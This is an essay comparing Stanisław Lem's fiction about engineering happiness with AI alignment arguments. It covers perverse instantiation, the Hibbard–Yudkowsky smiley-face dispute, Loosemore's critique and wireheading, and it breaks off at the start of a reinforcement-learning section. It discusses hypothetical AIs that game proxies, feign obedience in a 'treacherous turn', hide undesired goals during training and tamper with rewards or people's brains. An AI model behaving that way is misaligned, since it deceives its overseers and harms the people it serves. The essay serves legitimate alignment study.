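# Stanisław Lem's Manufactured-Happiness Stories and the Problem of Telling an AI to Make People Happy

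## Lem and the stories in question

Stanisław Lem (1921–2006) was a Polish writer of science fiction, satire and philosophy, best known abroad for the novel *Solaris* (1961). From the mid-1950s to the early 1980s he repeatedly wrote about people who try to make a whole society happy, kind or orderly by technical means, such as a drug, a machine, a medical treatment or a simulated world, with absurd or appalling results. Decades later, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) began to raise a similar-sounding worry, that an AI told to make people happy might follow the instruction literally and give them fixed smiles, drugged contentment or electrodes in the brain.

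Six of Lem's works of fiction and one long philosophical essay bear on the comparison. His scientific education and the number of governments he lived under are both relevant to these works.

### Medicine, war and cybernetics

Lem grew up in Lwów, Poland (now Lviv, Ukraine), in a family of Jewish descent. His father was a prosperous throat doctor. After the Soviet Union took the city in 1939, the Soviet authorities kept Lem out of the Polytechnic because of his "bourgeois" origin, so he studied medicine instead. In *Chance and Order*, an autobiographical essay for *The New Yorker*, Lem (1984) recalled that during the German occupation that followed, his family used false papers to stay out of the ghetto, and he stole ammunition for the Resistance from a German air force depot he could enter through his job. He also visited friends in the ghetto. As far as he knew, nearly all of them died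 in the gas chambers at Belzec in 1942.

Lem left a good deal out when he spoke publicly about his life. The American novelist Jonathan Lethem, writing in the London Review of Books after Lem's centenary, credits the scholar Agnieszka Gajewska with uncovering the extent of these omissions, which included the murder of many of his relatives. Lethem also takes a scene in the novel *His Master's Voice* (1968), where people wait in a prison yard for their turn to be shot, to be Lem's own experience of July 1941. Lem did say openly that he had lived in "radically different social systems" and had learned how fragile all of them were. His first realistic novel, which he finished in 1948, is about the staff of a psychiatric hospital trying to save their patients from the German occupiers.

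In 1946 the family moved to Kraków, having lost everything it owned. Lem completed his medical courses there but skipped the last examinations because a diploma might have meant a lifetime as an army doctor. His medical training influenced his fiction, and three of the seven works center on a drug or treatment that changes how a population feels or what it perceives.

More important for this subject, Lem took a job in 1947 with Mieczysław Choynowski, a psychologist and philosopher who ran a small circle in Kraków for the study of science itself. The circle also distributed scientific books arriving from the United States and Canada. Lem showed Choynowski a theory of the brain and a philosophical treatise he had written. Choynowski called both nonsense but took him on anyway, and made him read logic, statistics and scientific method. Lem could barely read English, so he worked through the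 books at night with a dictionary before passing them on to the universities that had ordered them.

They included the works of Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics. *Between an Animal and a Machine* (Majewski 2018), a study of Lem's essays, gives the usual definition of cybernetics as the science of control and communication in complex systems. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the result of its last action, compares it with a target and corrects itself. The same mathematics can describe an anti-aircraft gun and a nervous system. Wiener also wrote about machines that use past experience to change their behaviour and reach a goal more effectively. So Lem was thinking about machines that pursue goals before he wrote any of the stories considered here, and he got the idea from one of its originators.

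Lem's interest in cybernetics was risky. A philosophical dictionary published in Warsaw in 1955 called the field "a reactionary pseudoscience", and the official view in Poland changed only after 1956. Majewski repeats Lem's story that a learned panel met to discuss his novel *The Magellan Nebula* and accused him of smuggling cybernetics into it. Lem had tried to hide the subject under the invented name "mechaneuristics". He had been in trouble earlier for a summary of the dispute between Soviet geneticists and Trofim Lysenko, whose false theory of heredity the Soviet state backed. The summary did not flatter Lysenko, and the journal that printed it suffered as a result.

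### Two casts and seven works

Most of the fiction here belongs to one of two comic cycles. The hero of the first is Ijon Tichy, a space traveller who tells his own adventures. Jarzębski (1977), in *Stanislaw Lem, Rationalist and Visionary*, points out that Lem's mock preface to the cycle ranks Tichy with both Baron Münchhausen and Gulliver, an odd pair because Münchhausen lies for fun and Gulliver travels through allegories. Tichy does both. He lands on some planet, or in some future, and finds a society with peculiar arrangements, and people who think it perfectly reasonable explain its logic to him.

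Trurl and Klapaucius, the heroes of *The Cyberiad*, are robots and "constructors", freelance engineers of nearly unlimited skill. They live in a universe of kings, dragons and electronic knights, where machines regard human beings with disgust. Jarzębski finds them as much like fairy-tale sorcerers as future engineers. Tichy mostly arrives after somebody has reformed a society and sees how it turned out, but the constructors do the building themselves, so the reader can follow a plan to manufacture happiness from the first idea to its failure.

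*Return from the Stars* belongs to neither cycle. It is a serious novel about an astronaut who comes home to an Earth he no longer recognizes. *Summa Technologiae* is a long essay speculating on where technology might lead.

In order of first Polish publication, the seven are:

- The Twenty-Fourth Voyage of Ijon Tichy (story): Polish 1954 or 1955; English 1970.
- *Return from the Stars* (novel): Polish 1961; English 1980.
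- *Summa Technologiae* (essay): Polish 1964; English 2013.
- "Altruizine" (constructor story): Polish between 1965 and 1972; English 1974.
- "In Hot Pursuit of Happiness", in Polish *Kobyszczę* (constructor story): Polish 1971; English 1973.
- *The Futurological Congress* (short Tichy novel): Polish 1971; English 1974.
- *Observation on the Spot* (Tichy novel): Polish 1982; no English translation when Lethem wrote.

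Two of the Polish dates are inexact. The Twenty-Fourth Voyage came out in the collection *Sesame*, which Jarzębski dates to 1954, while later scholarship cites a 1955 edition. The range for "Altruizine" covers the three Polish editions of *The Cyberiad* from which Michael Kandel selected stories for his English translation.

The English *Cyberiad* of 1974 omits Lem's *In Hot Pursuit of Happiness*, the constructor story most directly concerned with engineering happiness, although the Polish *Cyberiad* has included it since the 1972 edition. Kandel's translation of the story had appeared in 1973 in *View from Another Shore*, an anthology of European science fiction. Readers who know the constructors only from the English *Cyberiad* have therefore met "Altruizine" but may never have heard of its companion. *Summa* did not appear in English for almost fifty years. Any claim that these works influenced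 English-speaking researchers has to fit these dates.

### From paradise to doubt

Lem's first science fiction books, *The Astronauts* (1951) and *The Magellan Nebula* (1955), describe a peaceful communist Earth, some decades ahead in the first and about a thousand years ahead in the second. According to Jarzębski, these novels treat it as axiomatic that a just social order must triumph, that science will solve every problem it meets, and that "kindness and general love will be ubiquitous". He thinks the characters suffer from being content with their fate. He also notices that *The Magellan Nebula* contradicts itself, since Lem several times interrupts his happy utopia to insist that the human soul is already complete and that nobody should tamper with it.

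Critics differ on how far Lem believed in this paradise. Jarzębski suspects that socialist realism, the official doctrine on how art should depict life under socialism, to some extent "thought for him". Kukulak (2014), in *Błąd pomiaru przesunięcia ku czerwieni* (roughly, "redshift uncertainty"), puts more weight on Lem's wish to write about space travel, which under Stalinism he could do only as a chapter in the story of communism's victory. Kukulak also argues that nothing interesting can happen on a perfect Earth, where there is no class conflict, nature is tame, the machines never fail and the heroes are too virtuous for revenge or ambition, so the author has to send people to other planets to have a story. Thirty years later, Lem said that he had wanted hope when the choice after the war seemed to lie between hope and despair, though by then he considered the books "devoid of any value".

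Lem's early story "The Agathotropic Hormone" deserves more notice than it gets. In Kukulak's summary, the people of an island defend themselves against American colonisers with a cactus juice that alters the mind of anyone who drinks it, making him a natural communist like the islanders. Lem invented this drug that makes people good at least a decade before "Altruizine", and in this story the side that uses it wins. Kukulak finds the story grotesque and doubts that it shows what Lem privately thought of communism, because Lem took a much more sober view of the system in a piece he wrote in the same years without hope of publishing it.

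The Twenty-Fourth Voyage, from the same collection, is already more ambiguous. Tichy gives an exploited people the orthodox Marxist advice to nationalise the factories. But the machine that brings order to their planet likes to arrange citizens in patterns, and Kukulak, following Jarzębski, remarks that this taste suggests Stalin or Mao more than President Eisenhower. Lem's doubts therefore seem to have begun before he could safely publish them openly.

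The change of leadership in the "Polish October" of 1956 loosened the censorship. Jarzębski dates the turn in Lem's work to that year, while Kukulak prefers 1955. In *Dialogues* (1957) Lem used cybernetics to analyse society as a network of information flows that breaks down when somebody blocks them. This was partly a diagnosis of what had gone wrong under Stalinism. The same book quotes Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, whose narrator refuses to let anyone calculate his happiness for him. *Eden* (1959) is a novel about a planet whose hidden rulers have tried to remake the population to a specification, failed, and suppressed the words people could have used to discuss the failure. The visiting astronauts consider liberating the inhabitants but decide against it. One argues that they would end up killing "anybody who dared to oppose their benefactors".

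Kukulak thinks Lem lost faith in both politics and technology in these years. He traces the loss of faith in technology largely to events rather than philosophy. Lem had watched Lysenko's methods ruin harvests and Soviet leaders keep launching gigantic schemes to remake nature even after Stalin's death. Kukulak points to LSD and the overpopulation forecasts of the time as influences on *The Futurological Congress*. In his reading, the drugs in that novel cure nothing and only ease suffering, like a narcotic that a doctor gives a dying patient.

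Jarzębski sums up the change by saying that the "Terrestrial Paradise" of the early novels returns twice "in a negative function", in *Return from the Stars*, where a compulsory treatment removes aggression from every child, and in *The Futurological Congress*. This count is too low. It leaves out the constructor tales, whose whole subject is the attempt to produce happiness, probably because he is mainly interested in how *The Cyberiad* mixes fairy tale and science fiction. He was also writing before *Observation on the Spot*, which Kukulak describes as setting two designs for an ideal state against each other, one totalitarian and one permissive.

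On another reading, Lem never stopped being a utopian. Majewski takes *Summa Technologiae* to be an elaborate utopian project in which humanity gives up haphazard biological evolution and redesigns its own body by plan, and he thinks it assumes that people are rational enough to do this. *Summa* appeared in 1964, three years after *Return from the Stars* and one year before the first edition of *The Cyberiad*, so Lem was writing hopeful essays and mocking stories in the same years. The two readings are compatible if Lem thought highly of what technology could do but doubted that anyone could use it to make people happy. That seems the most likely account, though it makes his move from hope to doubt less tidy than the critics suggest.

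In *Chance and Order*, Lem calls his own *Return from the Stars* a poor book because its treatment of social evil is too primitive. Even if a drug could suppress the evil people do to each other on purpose, he writes, no chemical acting on the brain would remove the unintended harm that arises from people's dependence on one another and their conflicts. This objection is relevant here because the harm that AI researchers had in mind doesn't require ill will either. In the same essay, Lem says he has given up both utopia and dystopia as extremes that repel him or leave him indifferent.

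### The question and its terms

Comparing the stories with the worry about AI requires four terms. Here, an *agent* is anything that acts towards a goal, whether a person, a robot or a computer program.

A *happiness goal* is an instruction or objective to make people happy, or to produce some measured sign of happiness. An *optimiser* is an agent that searches its available actions for the one that scores highest on its objective. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what someone really wants, as a smile may be for happiness.

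A household thermostat illustrates the difference between a goal, a proxy and an optimiser. The owner wants the people in the room to be comfortable. Comfort is hard to measure, so the device uses the temperature at one spot on the wall as a proxy. The thermostat follows a fixed rule, so it is not an optimiser and will never find that warming the one spot is easier than warming the room. An optimiser with the same objective might find this, and would then score perfectly while leaving everybody cold. The worry about AI is roughly the same, with happiness in place of warmth and a very capable agent in place of the thermostat.

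Attempts to make people happy clearly go wrong in Lem's stories. Whether the stories show the failure that AI researchers later described, or only something that resembles it, depends on who or what does the searching in each one, what it has been told to aim at, and where the result departs from what anybody wanted. In *Return from the Stars*, human beings imposed the treatment by law. Altruizine is a substance, so it doesn't search for anything. The machine in the Twenty-Fourth Voyage acts on an instruction, but the instruction concerns order rather than happiness. Trurl comes closer to the failure the researchers described, since he is a machine who wants to produce happiness and tries one design after another.

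## What goes wrong when an AI is told to make people happy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the failure that worried AI researchers *perverse instantiation*. In *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more intelligent than people, Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote a human value such as happiness. The programmer has to turn this wish into a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number so that the AI can prefer outcomes with higher numbers. To *instantiate* a goal is to bring about a state of affairs that fits it. Usually many would fit, and the AI may pick one that nobody had in mind.

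### Smiles and electrodes

Bostrom defines perverse instantiation in the eighth chapter. Wolf-Brenner's *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions* quotes the definition from the second edition, in which an AI finds a method that meets every condition of its final goal but "violates the intentions of the programmers" who set it. A *final goal* is one that the AI pursues for its own sake, not as a step towards something else.

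In a perverse instantiation, the AI passes every test the programmers wrote down, using a method it came up with itself, but the result isn't what they intended. The standard is the programmers' intention, which may differ from what the people affected would have wanted. If the programmers had wanted electrodes in every head, the same outcome would be an atrocity but not a perverse instantiation. This matters for Lem, whose reformers sometimes get exactly what they planned.

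The philosopher John Danaher retells Bostrom's examples in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). The programmers tell the AI to make people smile, expecting it to tell jokes. Instead, it paralyses everybody's facial muscles into a permanent beaming smile, which is much easier than amusing them. If the programmers anticipate this and forbid the AI to interfere directly with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask for happiness rather than smiles, with the order "make us happy", the AI implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains and leaves them in a permanent "bliss loop".

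Danaher attributes the programmers' blind spot to habit. People never consider most of the ways to reach a goal because those ways are so far from what they expect, but a machine without the same filters need not skip them. Bostrom adds that people may not currently be able to think of some perverse instantiations, in which case no list of forbidden methods can be complete.

A frozen smile is a poor sign of happiness, and a better measurement would show that. The electrodes are a harder case, because the people who have them may really feel intense pleasure. Whether the AI has then failed depends on whether people want only the feeling. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, discusses this question in the essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. The futurist Greg Stock had told him that pills would one day give people more of the joy of scientific discovery than real discoveries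 could. Yudkowsky answered that he would never take them. In his view, a discovery has its full value only if somebody really makes it and enjoys it, so no measurement of feelings, however accurate, could serve as the whole goal. A hedonist, who thinks pleasant experience is the only thing good in itself, would have to call the bliss loop a success. Bostrom's definition avoids this dispute because it depends only on what the programmers meant.

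### Misheard orders, malice and malfunction

In Bostrom's cases of perverse instantiation, the AI has exactly the goal its programmers wrote, and that goal was flawed before they gave it to the AI. This is easy to confuse with a machine mishearing an order and pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. *Intended goal* (Yudkowsky, 2015), a short glossary entry, makes the same distinction between what a programmer intends and the function the programmer actually encodes.

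The AI doesn't bear anyone ill will, either. A commenter in *Superintelligence 12*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, points out that fictional genies try to trick the person making the wish, to prove a point about rash wishes. Bostrom's AI pursues only the goal, even when this harms things the order didn't mention.

The reading group's guide also uses a GPS device to distinguish perverse instantiation from a malfunction. If a driver types in the wrong address, the device guides the car efficiently to the wrong place. If somebody wires the device incorrectly, it probably won't work. Perverse instantiation resembles the wrong address, since every part of the machine does its job. Better engineering of those parts therefore doesn't help, and may produce the wrong result sooner.

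Wolf-Brenner thinks that the whole concept is too vague because it depends so much on the word "intention". The instruction "Make us smile" doesn't specify what counts as a smile, whether the AI should maximise the number, length or intensity of smiles, or who "us" is, so smiling corpses might qualify. Wolf-Brenner compares the AI to someone who makes a ham sandwich for a guest without knowing that the guest is a vegetarian. The sandwich-maker hasn't violated anyone's intentions, and the fault lies with whoever gave an incomplete order.

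His other complaint is more interesting. People use AI precisely because it finds solutions they haven't thought of. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game astonished everyone, including its makers, and AlphaGo itself put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. Nobody had intended that move. In another experiment, AI agents playing hide-and-seek learned to surf on crates to get over their opponents' shelters, because of the way the game handled movement. If every unforeseen method counts as a violation of intentions, then some of the best results in AI are perverse instantiations too. Nor can programmers look through all the methods in advance. With only three basic actions, there are already 59,049 different sequences of ten. (Wolf-Brenner says "well over 500", which undersells his own point.)

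He suggests that people may be confusing "unintended" with "unanticipated", which seems right. The distinction also suggests a repair, which is to describe the method to the programmers before the AI carries it out and ask whether it is the kind of thing they wanted. The makers of AlphaGo would have been delighted with the 37th move, but no programmer who asked for smiles would accept the paralysis. The question has to come beforehand, because an AI that can put electrodes into brains can also make the programmers approve afterwards.

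### The smiley-face dispute

Before Bostrom's book, Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, offered the smile as a way to make AI safe in *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the journal *Computer Graphics* (Hibbard, 2001). He wanted to give intelligent machines emotions, above all an unconditional love for all humans, rather than control them with laws. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever a machine had just done and unhappiness would discourage it. The machines could also learn to predict people's future happiness and aim at that.

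Yudkowsky objected early to this kind of machine. In a May 2003 e-mail, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) quotes him as saying that either "euphoride", evidently a drug that makes people euphoric, or quintillions of tiny manufactured mannequins would satisfy it. He added that the machine would appear to work as long as it lacked the power to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight.

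Hibbard replied that this describes a reflex, not an intelligence. An intelligent mind builds a model of the world and uses it to predict long-term effects. Such a model would connect human happiness with family, friends, food, freedom and meaningful work, and drug addiction with unhappiness. He gave himself as an example. Something as simple as the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moves him, yet it never occurs to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

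In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume Bostrom was co-editing, in which he replaced the mannequins with the image that people remember. He imagined engineers training a neural network to tell smiling faces from frowning ones and making its output the goal of a superintelligence, and asked whether the galaxy would end up covered in molecule-sized pictures of smiley faces. He also told a much-repeated story about the US Army, in which a network meant to spot tanks had instead learned to spot cloudy days.

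Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued over the draft that June in a mailing-list thread headed *Two draft papers*. Hibbard (2006) complained that he had never proposed to use networks like the army's, and that Yudkowsky was assuming an incompetent version of his idea. He said that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that reads human expressions better than people do, and that no tiny picture would fool it. He had also revised his proposal in 2004, so that the machine would keep relearning how to recognise happiness, checked by whether the people it currently recognises agree.

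Yudkowsky (2006) answered the next day that he was describing a problem with learning from examples in general. His central point was that "The AI *is* the code", so there is no separate mind to review the instructions and reject them as silly, as programmers tend to imagine. While the AI is young, it cannot fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, so nobody has occasion to teach it that they don't count. Once it can, correction comes too late, because a few frowning programmers weigh very little against a vast number of tiny smiles. He saw no relevant difference in the 2004 version.

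In his next message, Hibbard (2006) said that Yudkowsky was relying on particular bad examples and had proved nothing general. He challenged his critics, in words repeated later in the thread, to show the failure in a machine that recognises human emotions as accurately as any person does. On a web page, *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradictory assumptions, namely that the AI is clever enough to take over the galaxy and that it is too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

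This answer overlooks the difference between being able to tell two things apart and caring which one you get. The superintelligence could know every difference between a molecular picture and a living face while its objective gave both the highest score. Hibbard's appeal to intelligence can even weaken his case, since an AI that clearly distinguishes smiles from happiness, and gets its reinforcement from smiles, has more reason to concentrate on the smiles. His 2004 check has a similar weakness, because the machine's own recogniser determines who counts as a person whose agreement matters.

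Yudkowsky's scenario also has a weakness. It assumes that engineers freeze a crude recogniser early and never correct it, but by 2004 Hibbard was proposing to keep correcting it. Yudkowsky had responded by 2011, in a paper that the critic Loosemore quotes at length in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). He wrote that even if the engineers somehow excluded every tiny picture and doll, the AI would fill the galaxy with as many smiling human faces as the available matter allows, so perfect recognition would not solve the problem.

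The disagreement had narrowed by the time of the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), in which Hibbard argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn human values. He compared this to language, where programs that learned from large amounts of real usage had done better than linguists' written rules. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute where Yudkowsky worked, agreed that such a machine could learn human values but denied that it would therefore act on them. He compared making it do so to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant. Hibbard admitted that he had no proof of a solution. He was more afraid of an AI that understood its rich and powerful owners perfectly and dominated everyone else for their benefit.

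### The argument in five premises

Without the galaxies and the electrodes, the argument looks like this:

1. The objective rewards a proxy for what people want, or only one part of what they want.
2. The optimiser is competent. It searches widely and predicts well how each action will score.
3. Some extreme action scores very high and costs little.
4. Nothing in the objective counts against that action.
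5. Nobody can notice the problem and correct it in time.

The conclusion is that the optimiser takes the extreme action and people have to live with the result.

The first four premises can all hold at once, and researchers have watched it happen on a small scale. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, describes an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent could earn the reward by turning the block upside down. In the computer game *Coast Runners*, an AI steering a boat circled the marina hitting targets instead of completing the course. These cases are funny because the fifth premise was false, since the researchers saw what had happened and could change the reward.

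The fifth premise makes the difference between a nuisance and a catastrophe, and it has the least direct support. Bostrom defends it with the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is too strong for anyone to stop. Danaher warns in his IEET commentary that assumptions of this sort carry "significant epistemic costs". One such cost is that good behaviour stops being evidence of honesty if an honest AI and a pretending one look exactly alike.

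The second premise can be answered differently, by pointing out that nobody has to build an optimiser. One participant in the *Superintelligence 12* discussion cites the economist Herbert Simon, who observed that people *satisfice*, meaning that they settle for something good enough. Bostrom objects that an AI built to do this can never be quite certain that it has met even a modest target, so it may keep working to make sure. Telling it to stop at 95 percent certainty doesn't guarantee that it will get there by a method people would have chosen. These objections weaken the proposal but don't refute it, because a satisficer might still stop at telling jokes, depending on the order in which it considers its options.

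People who dispute the fourth premise usually want to write a better objective. Yudkowsky, whom Danaher quotes, replies that getting most of human values right is like dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number, which doesn't connect the caller to somebody 90 percent like the right person. The comparison fits an optimiser that pushes as hard as it can on whatever the programmers left out. With a weaker optimiser, a nearly correct objective may well give nearly correct results.

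### An example with numbers

Suppose programmers give an AI one point for every minute a person spends smiling and subtract one point for every unit of cost. The AI can choose among three actions. The figures for these actions are invented and are per person per day.

| Action | Minutes of smiling | Cost | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tell jokes | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Improve people's health, housing and company | 60 | 50 | 10 |
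| Paralyse the facial muscles | 1,440 | 10 | 1,430 |

Paralysis scores almost a hundred times as high as the jokes because it keeps people smiling for all 1,440 minutes of the day, and the action that does people the most good scores lowest.

While the AI has no way to paralyse anyone, it tells jokes, and the programmers are pleased with it. It already has a small fault, because it chooses jokes over better housing, but they might never notice. As soon as it can paralyse people, it switches to doing that, even though nobody has changed its objective and nothing has broken.

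The obvious fixes help little. The programmers could decide that nobody needs more than an hour of smiling a day and give no points beyond 60 minutes. Paralysis would then score 50 (60 minus 10) and still come first. They could instead subtract a penalty for paralysis, but it would have to exceed 1,415 points to put the jokes ahead, and it would only work against a method they had thought of. If the AI can also stimulate the brain directly for a deduction of 25 points, that action scores 1,415 and the penalty doesn't apply. A penalty for doing anything to people without their consent would cover both methods. But the programmers would then have to define consent, and because the AI is good at getting people to consent, they would face roughly the same problem they had with happiness.

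### Loosemore's objection

Richard Loosemore, of Wells College, thinks that all of these scenarios are incoherent. The title of his 2014 paper comes from a *New Yorker* article in which Gary Marcus imagined a computer that maximises human pleasure by putting everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore also criticises Muehlhauser's example of a superintelligence that rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. He writes that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, and he finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent for having the same idea.

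Loosemore also argues that the scenarios assume one particular design, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. An AI of this kind stores its knowledge and goals as explicit statements and calculates which action best serves the goals. The scenarios also contain a hidden assumption, the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Once the machine concludes that the dopamine drip is the right way to make people happy, it treats that conclusion as final, whatever anyone says. Loosemore objects that a superintelligence would know that its concepts are fuzzy, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it had to cut its search short somewhere. The scenario works only if the machine answers "I don't care" when its programmers tell it that the drip plan is a perfect example of a design error. He thinks no coherent mind could know that it is fallible and still act as though it were not.

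He prefers a different design, *swarm relaxation*, in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. No single statement of a goal decides what the system does, so no single mistake can ruin it. He argues that nobody has ever built a general intelligence of the logical kind, while the roughly seven billion humans alive when he wrote were all swarm systems. He expects that a logical AI would notice the contradiction and rebuild itself as a swarm. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore's version of the paper for the forum LessWrong, is more cautious and says the machine would make itself "(probably) safer".

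The standard reply accepts that the machine knows everything Loosemore says it knows, where "knowing" an intention means being able to predict what the programmers would say about a plan. Bostrom writes, in a passage that Danaher's IEET commentary quotes, that the AI may well understand that people meant something else, but that its final goal is to make them happy, "not to do what the programmers meant when they wrote the code". It would care what they meant only when this was useful, for instance to seem obedient until they could no longer switch it off. This reply relies on Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, presented with some caveats in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

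People do this all the time. A tax adviser may know exactly what a legislature meant by an exemption and use it for something else, because the client is paying for a lower tax bill. The adviser has no goal of doing what the legislature meant, so he can do this without being confused or thinking himself infallible. Likewise, the nanny can have every doubt about her reasoning that Loosemore wants her to have. She can check whether the drip produces the most pleasure and how sure she is of that. None of these doubts is about whether to maximise pleasure, because that is her goal and not a belief that evidence could show to be false.

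Some of Loosemore's case still holds. Yudkowsky had suggested that an AI trying to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so by rewiring the programmers. Loosemore reasonably asks why a machine with orders to check before acting would rewire anyone's brain before it had checked. An AI that treats approval as one more quantity to increase will look for easy ways to get it, but the fourth premise would not apply to a machine that really had a rule blocking every action until the programmers agreed. Loosemore's seven billion swarms are less reassuring, because many of them have forced things on other people for those people's own good, knowing that they objected.

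### After language models

Hibbard's comparison with language has held up well. The AI systems that most people now use are language models, which developers train on enormous quantities of human writing and then train further to follow instructions. If someone asks one for something to make their grandmother smile, it will not suggest a nerve toxin. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) write in *Positive Alignment* that models now follow instructions more reliably, and they cite a 2023 OpenAI source for the claim that refusals of harmful requests have risen from almost none to more than 97 percent. Loosemore also deserves some credit, because a neural network's knowledge is spread over billions of numbers, so it looks more like his swarm than his logical machine.

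A superintelligence given orders in words therefore seems less likely to take "make us happy" absurdly literally than it did in 2014. Its understanding may still fail in strange cases. Rujević (2024), in *From Croesus to Computers*, treats perverse instantiation as the old philosophical problem of defining terms, and expects that training on vast amounts of data may teach a machine the range of things to which a word applies. It would not settle what the word means. A model might learn which ordinary scenes people call happy and still have no basis for judging a ward full of people with electrodes in their heads, since people disagree about whether to call that happiness.

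Developers also direct an AI by rewarding it in training. A reward based on whether users liked an answer is a proxy, however well the model understands English. One known result is sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a company that trains an AI to delight its users. They argue that the AI would end up with whatever inclinations happened to produce delighted users during training, which need not amount to wanting people to be delighted. Given enough power, the AI might satisfy those inclinations better without any happy humans.

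This argument differs from the one about smiley faces. Hibbard's engineers chose a goal and the machine carried it out too well. In the 2025 version, nobody chooses the AI's final goal, so strictly speaking there is no perverse instantiation. That makes the argument harder to answer with a better definition of happiness. It is also harder to test, because it no longer predicts which goals the AI would have.

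DeepMind (2022) uses two imaginary systems to show how difficult testing could be. One does what its designers intend. The other pursues an undesired goal but is smart enough to predict that it will be penalised for showing it. Both behave the same way in training. Hibbard and Loosemore would have predicted the good behaviour of today's models, which counts in their favour, but Yudkowsky and Bostrom also predicted good behaviour from weak systems. The two sides disagree about what a much more capable system would do if it had an attractive way to score well that went against its developers' known wishes.

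Some researchers want to give AI something like a happiness goal again, in a more careful form. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, compare work on AI safety to twentieth-century psychology, which studied illness much more than the good life. Preventing harm makes a model "not-unsafe", in their phrase, but doesn't give it a worthwhile goal. They want human flourishing to become a technical target alongside safety. By flourishing they mean a mixture of health, satisfaction with life, purpose, character and close relationships, which may vary between cultures and people. They warn against any AI that treats well-being as a single objective to maximise, and want people and communities to choose for themselves what the system pursues on their behalf.

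A proposal like this addresses the right premises. It has no single smile score, and a system that must leave people in charge of their own goals has a reason not to paralyse them. But training needs some kind of score, so developers who aim for flourishing will have to measure it with questionnaires, ratings or another model's judgement, which are all proxies too. Laukkonen and colleagues say they have no full solution. Their emphasis on consent would rule out Bostrom's electrodes, which the AI implants in everybody without asking. It gives less guidance about a person who asks for the electrodes, because Laukkonen and colleagues reject both imposing goals on people and satisfying every preference.

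## Wireheading the agent and wireheading the people it serves

Bostrom's electrodes go back to a real experiment on rats. AI researchers got the word *wireheading* from the same experiment, by way of science fiction, and it now refers to two different failures. An AI may tamper with its own reward, or it may tamper with the people it serves. Researchers have proposed several remedies for the first failure, but they do not prevent the second.

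### From rats to wireheads

In 1953 the psychologist James Olds came to McGill University in Montreal to learn how to study the brain directly. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, describes how Olds made an electrode from insulated wire and implanted it in a rat. He wanted to record from a region that controls sleep, but first he had to know whether a shock there was pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. He put the rat in an open enclosure and used a hand-held button to give it brief shocks. The rat kept going back to where it had last been shocked. The electrode had missed its target and landed in a different nerve pathway.

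Olds found that he could steer the rat by rewarding each step with a small shock. He led it from one corner of a box to another within five minutes, and after that he could send it almost anywhere. He then kept food from it for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. The rat learned to go halfway down the right arm, where he gave it the shock, and always stopped there, never reaching the food.

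The rat then got a lever that let it shock itself. Olds and Milner announced the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). The first rat with a lever pressed it about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current, the rat pressed the lever about seven more times and went to sleep.

Later rats pressed much faster, up to 7,000 times an hour (Olds, 1958, *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*). Some rats had to cross an electrified grid to get from one lever to another, and they put up with far more pain than rats that hadn't eaten for a day would accept for food.

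Everitt, Hutter and colleagues write in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that the rats in the experiment forgot even to eat and sleep, but Olds's own figures are more mixed. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, but then it slept, and started again when it woke. A rat with an electrode in the septal area, the region in the title of the 1954 paper, pressed 1,000 times if it had one hour a day, and still only about 1,000 times if it had the whole day. So whether the animal ever has enough depends on where the electrode is. The pressing rate is also only a proxy for pleasure, because it measures how hard a rat will work for a shock, not how the shock feels.

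The American writer Larry Niven applied the idea to people. In his 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy*, a detective investigates the death of an old friend, who apparently starved in a locked apartment while a device plugged into his head stimulated his brain's pleasure centre. Niven called people addicted to such devices wireheads. His *Ringworld* novels add the "tasp", which stimulates another person's pleasure centre from a distance. People in that world regard using it without consent as a violation.

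Both failures appear in this history. A rat with a lever raises its own reward, as does Niven's addict. On that Sunday morning, however, Olds held the button and could use it to steer the rat wherever he liked. AI researchers mostly use "wireheading" for the first case, in which a machine gains control of its own reward. Bostrom's example is the second case, in which an AI controls the current through wires in people's heads.

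### The two objectives

Most of the technical work on this subject concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time.

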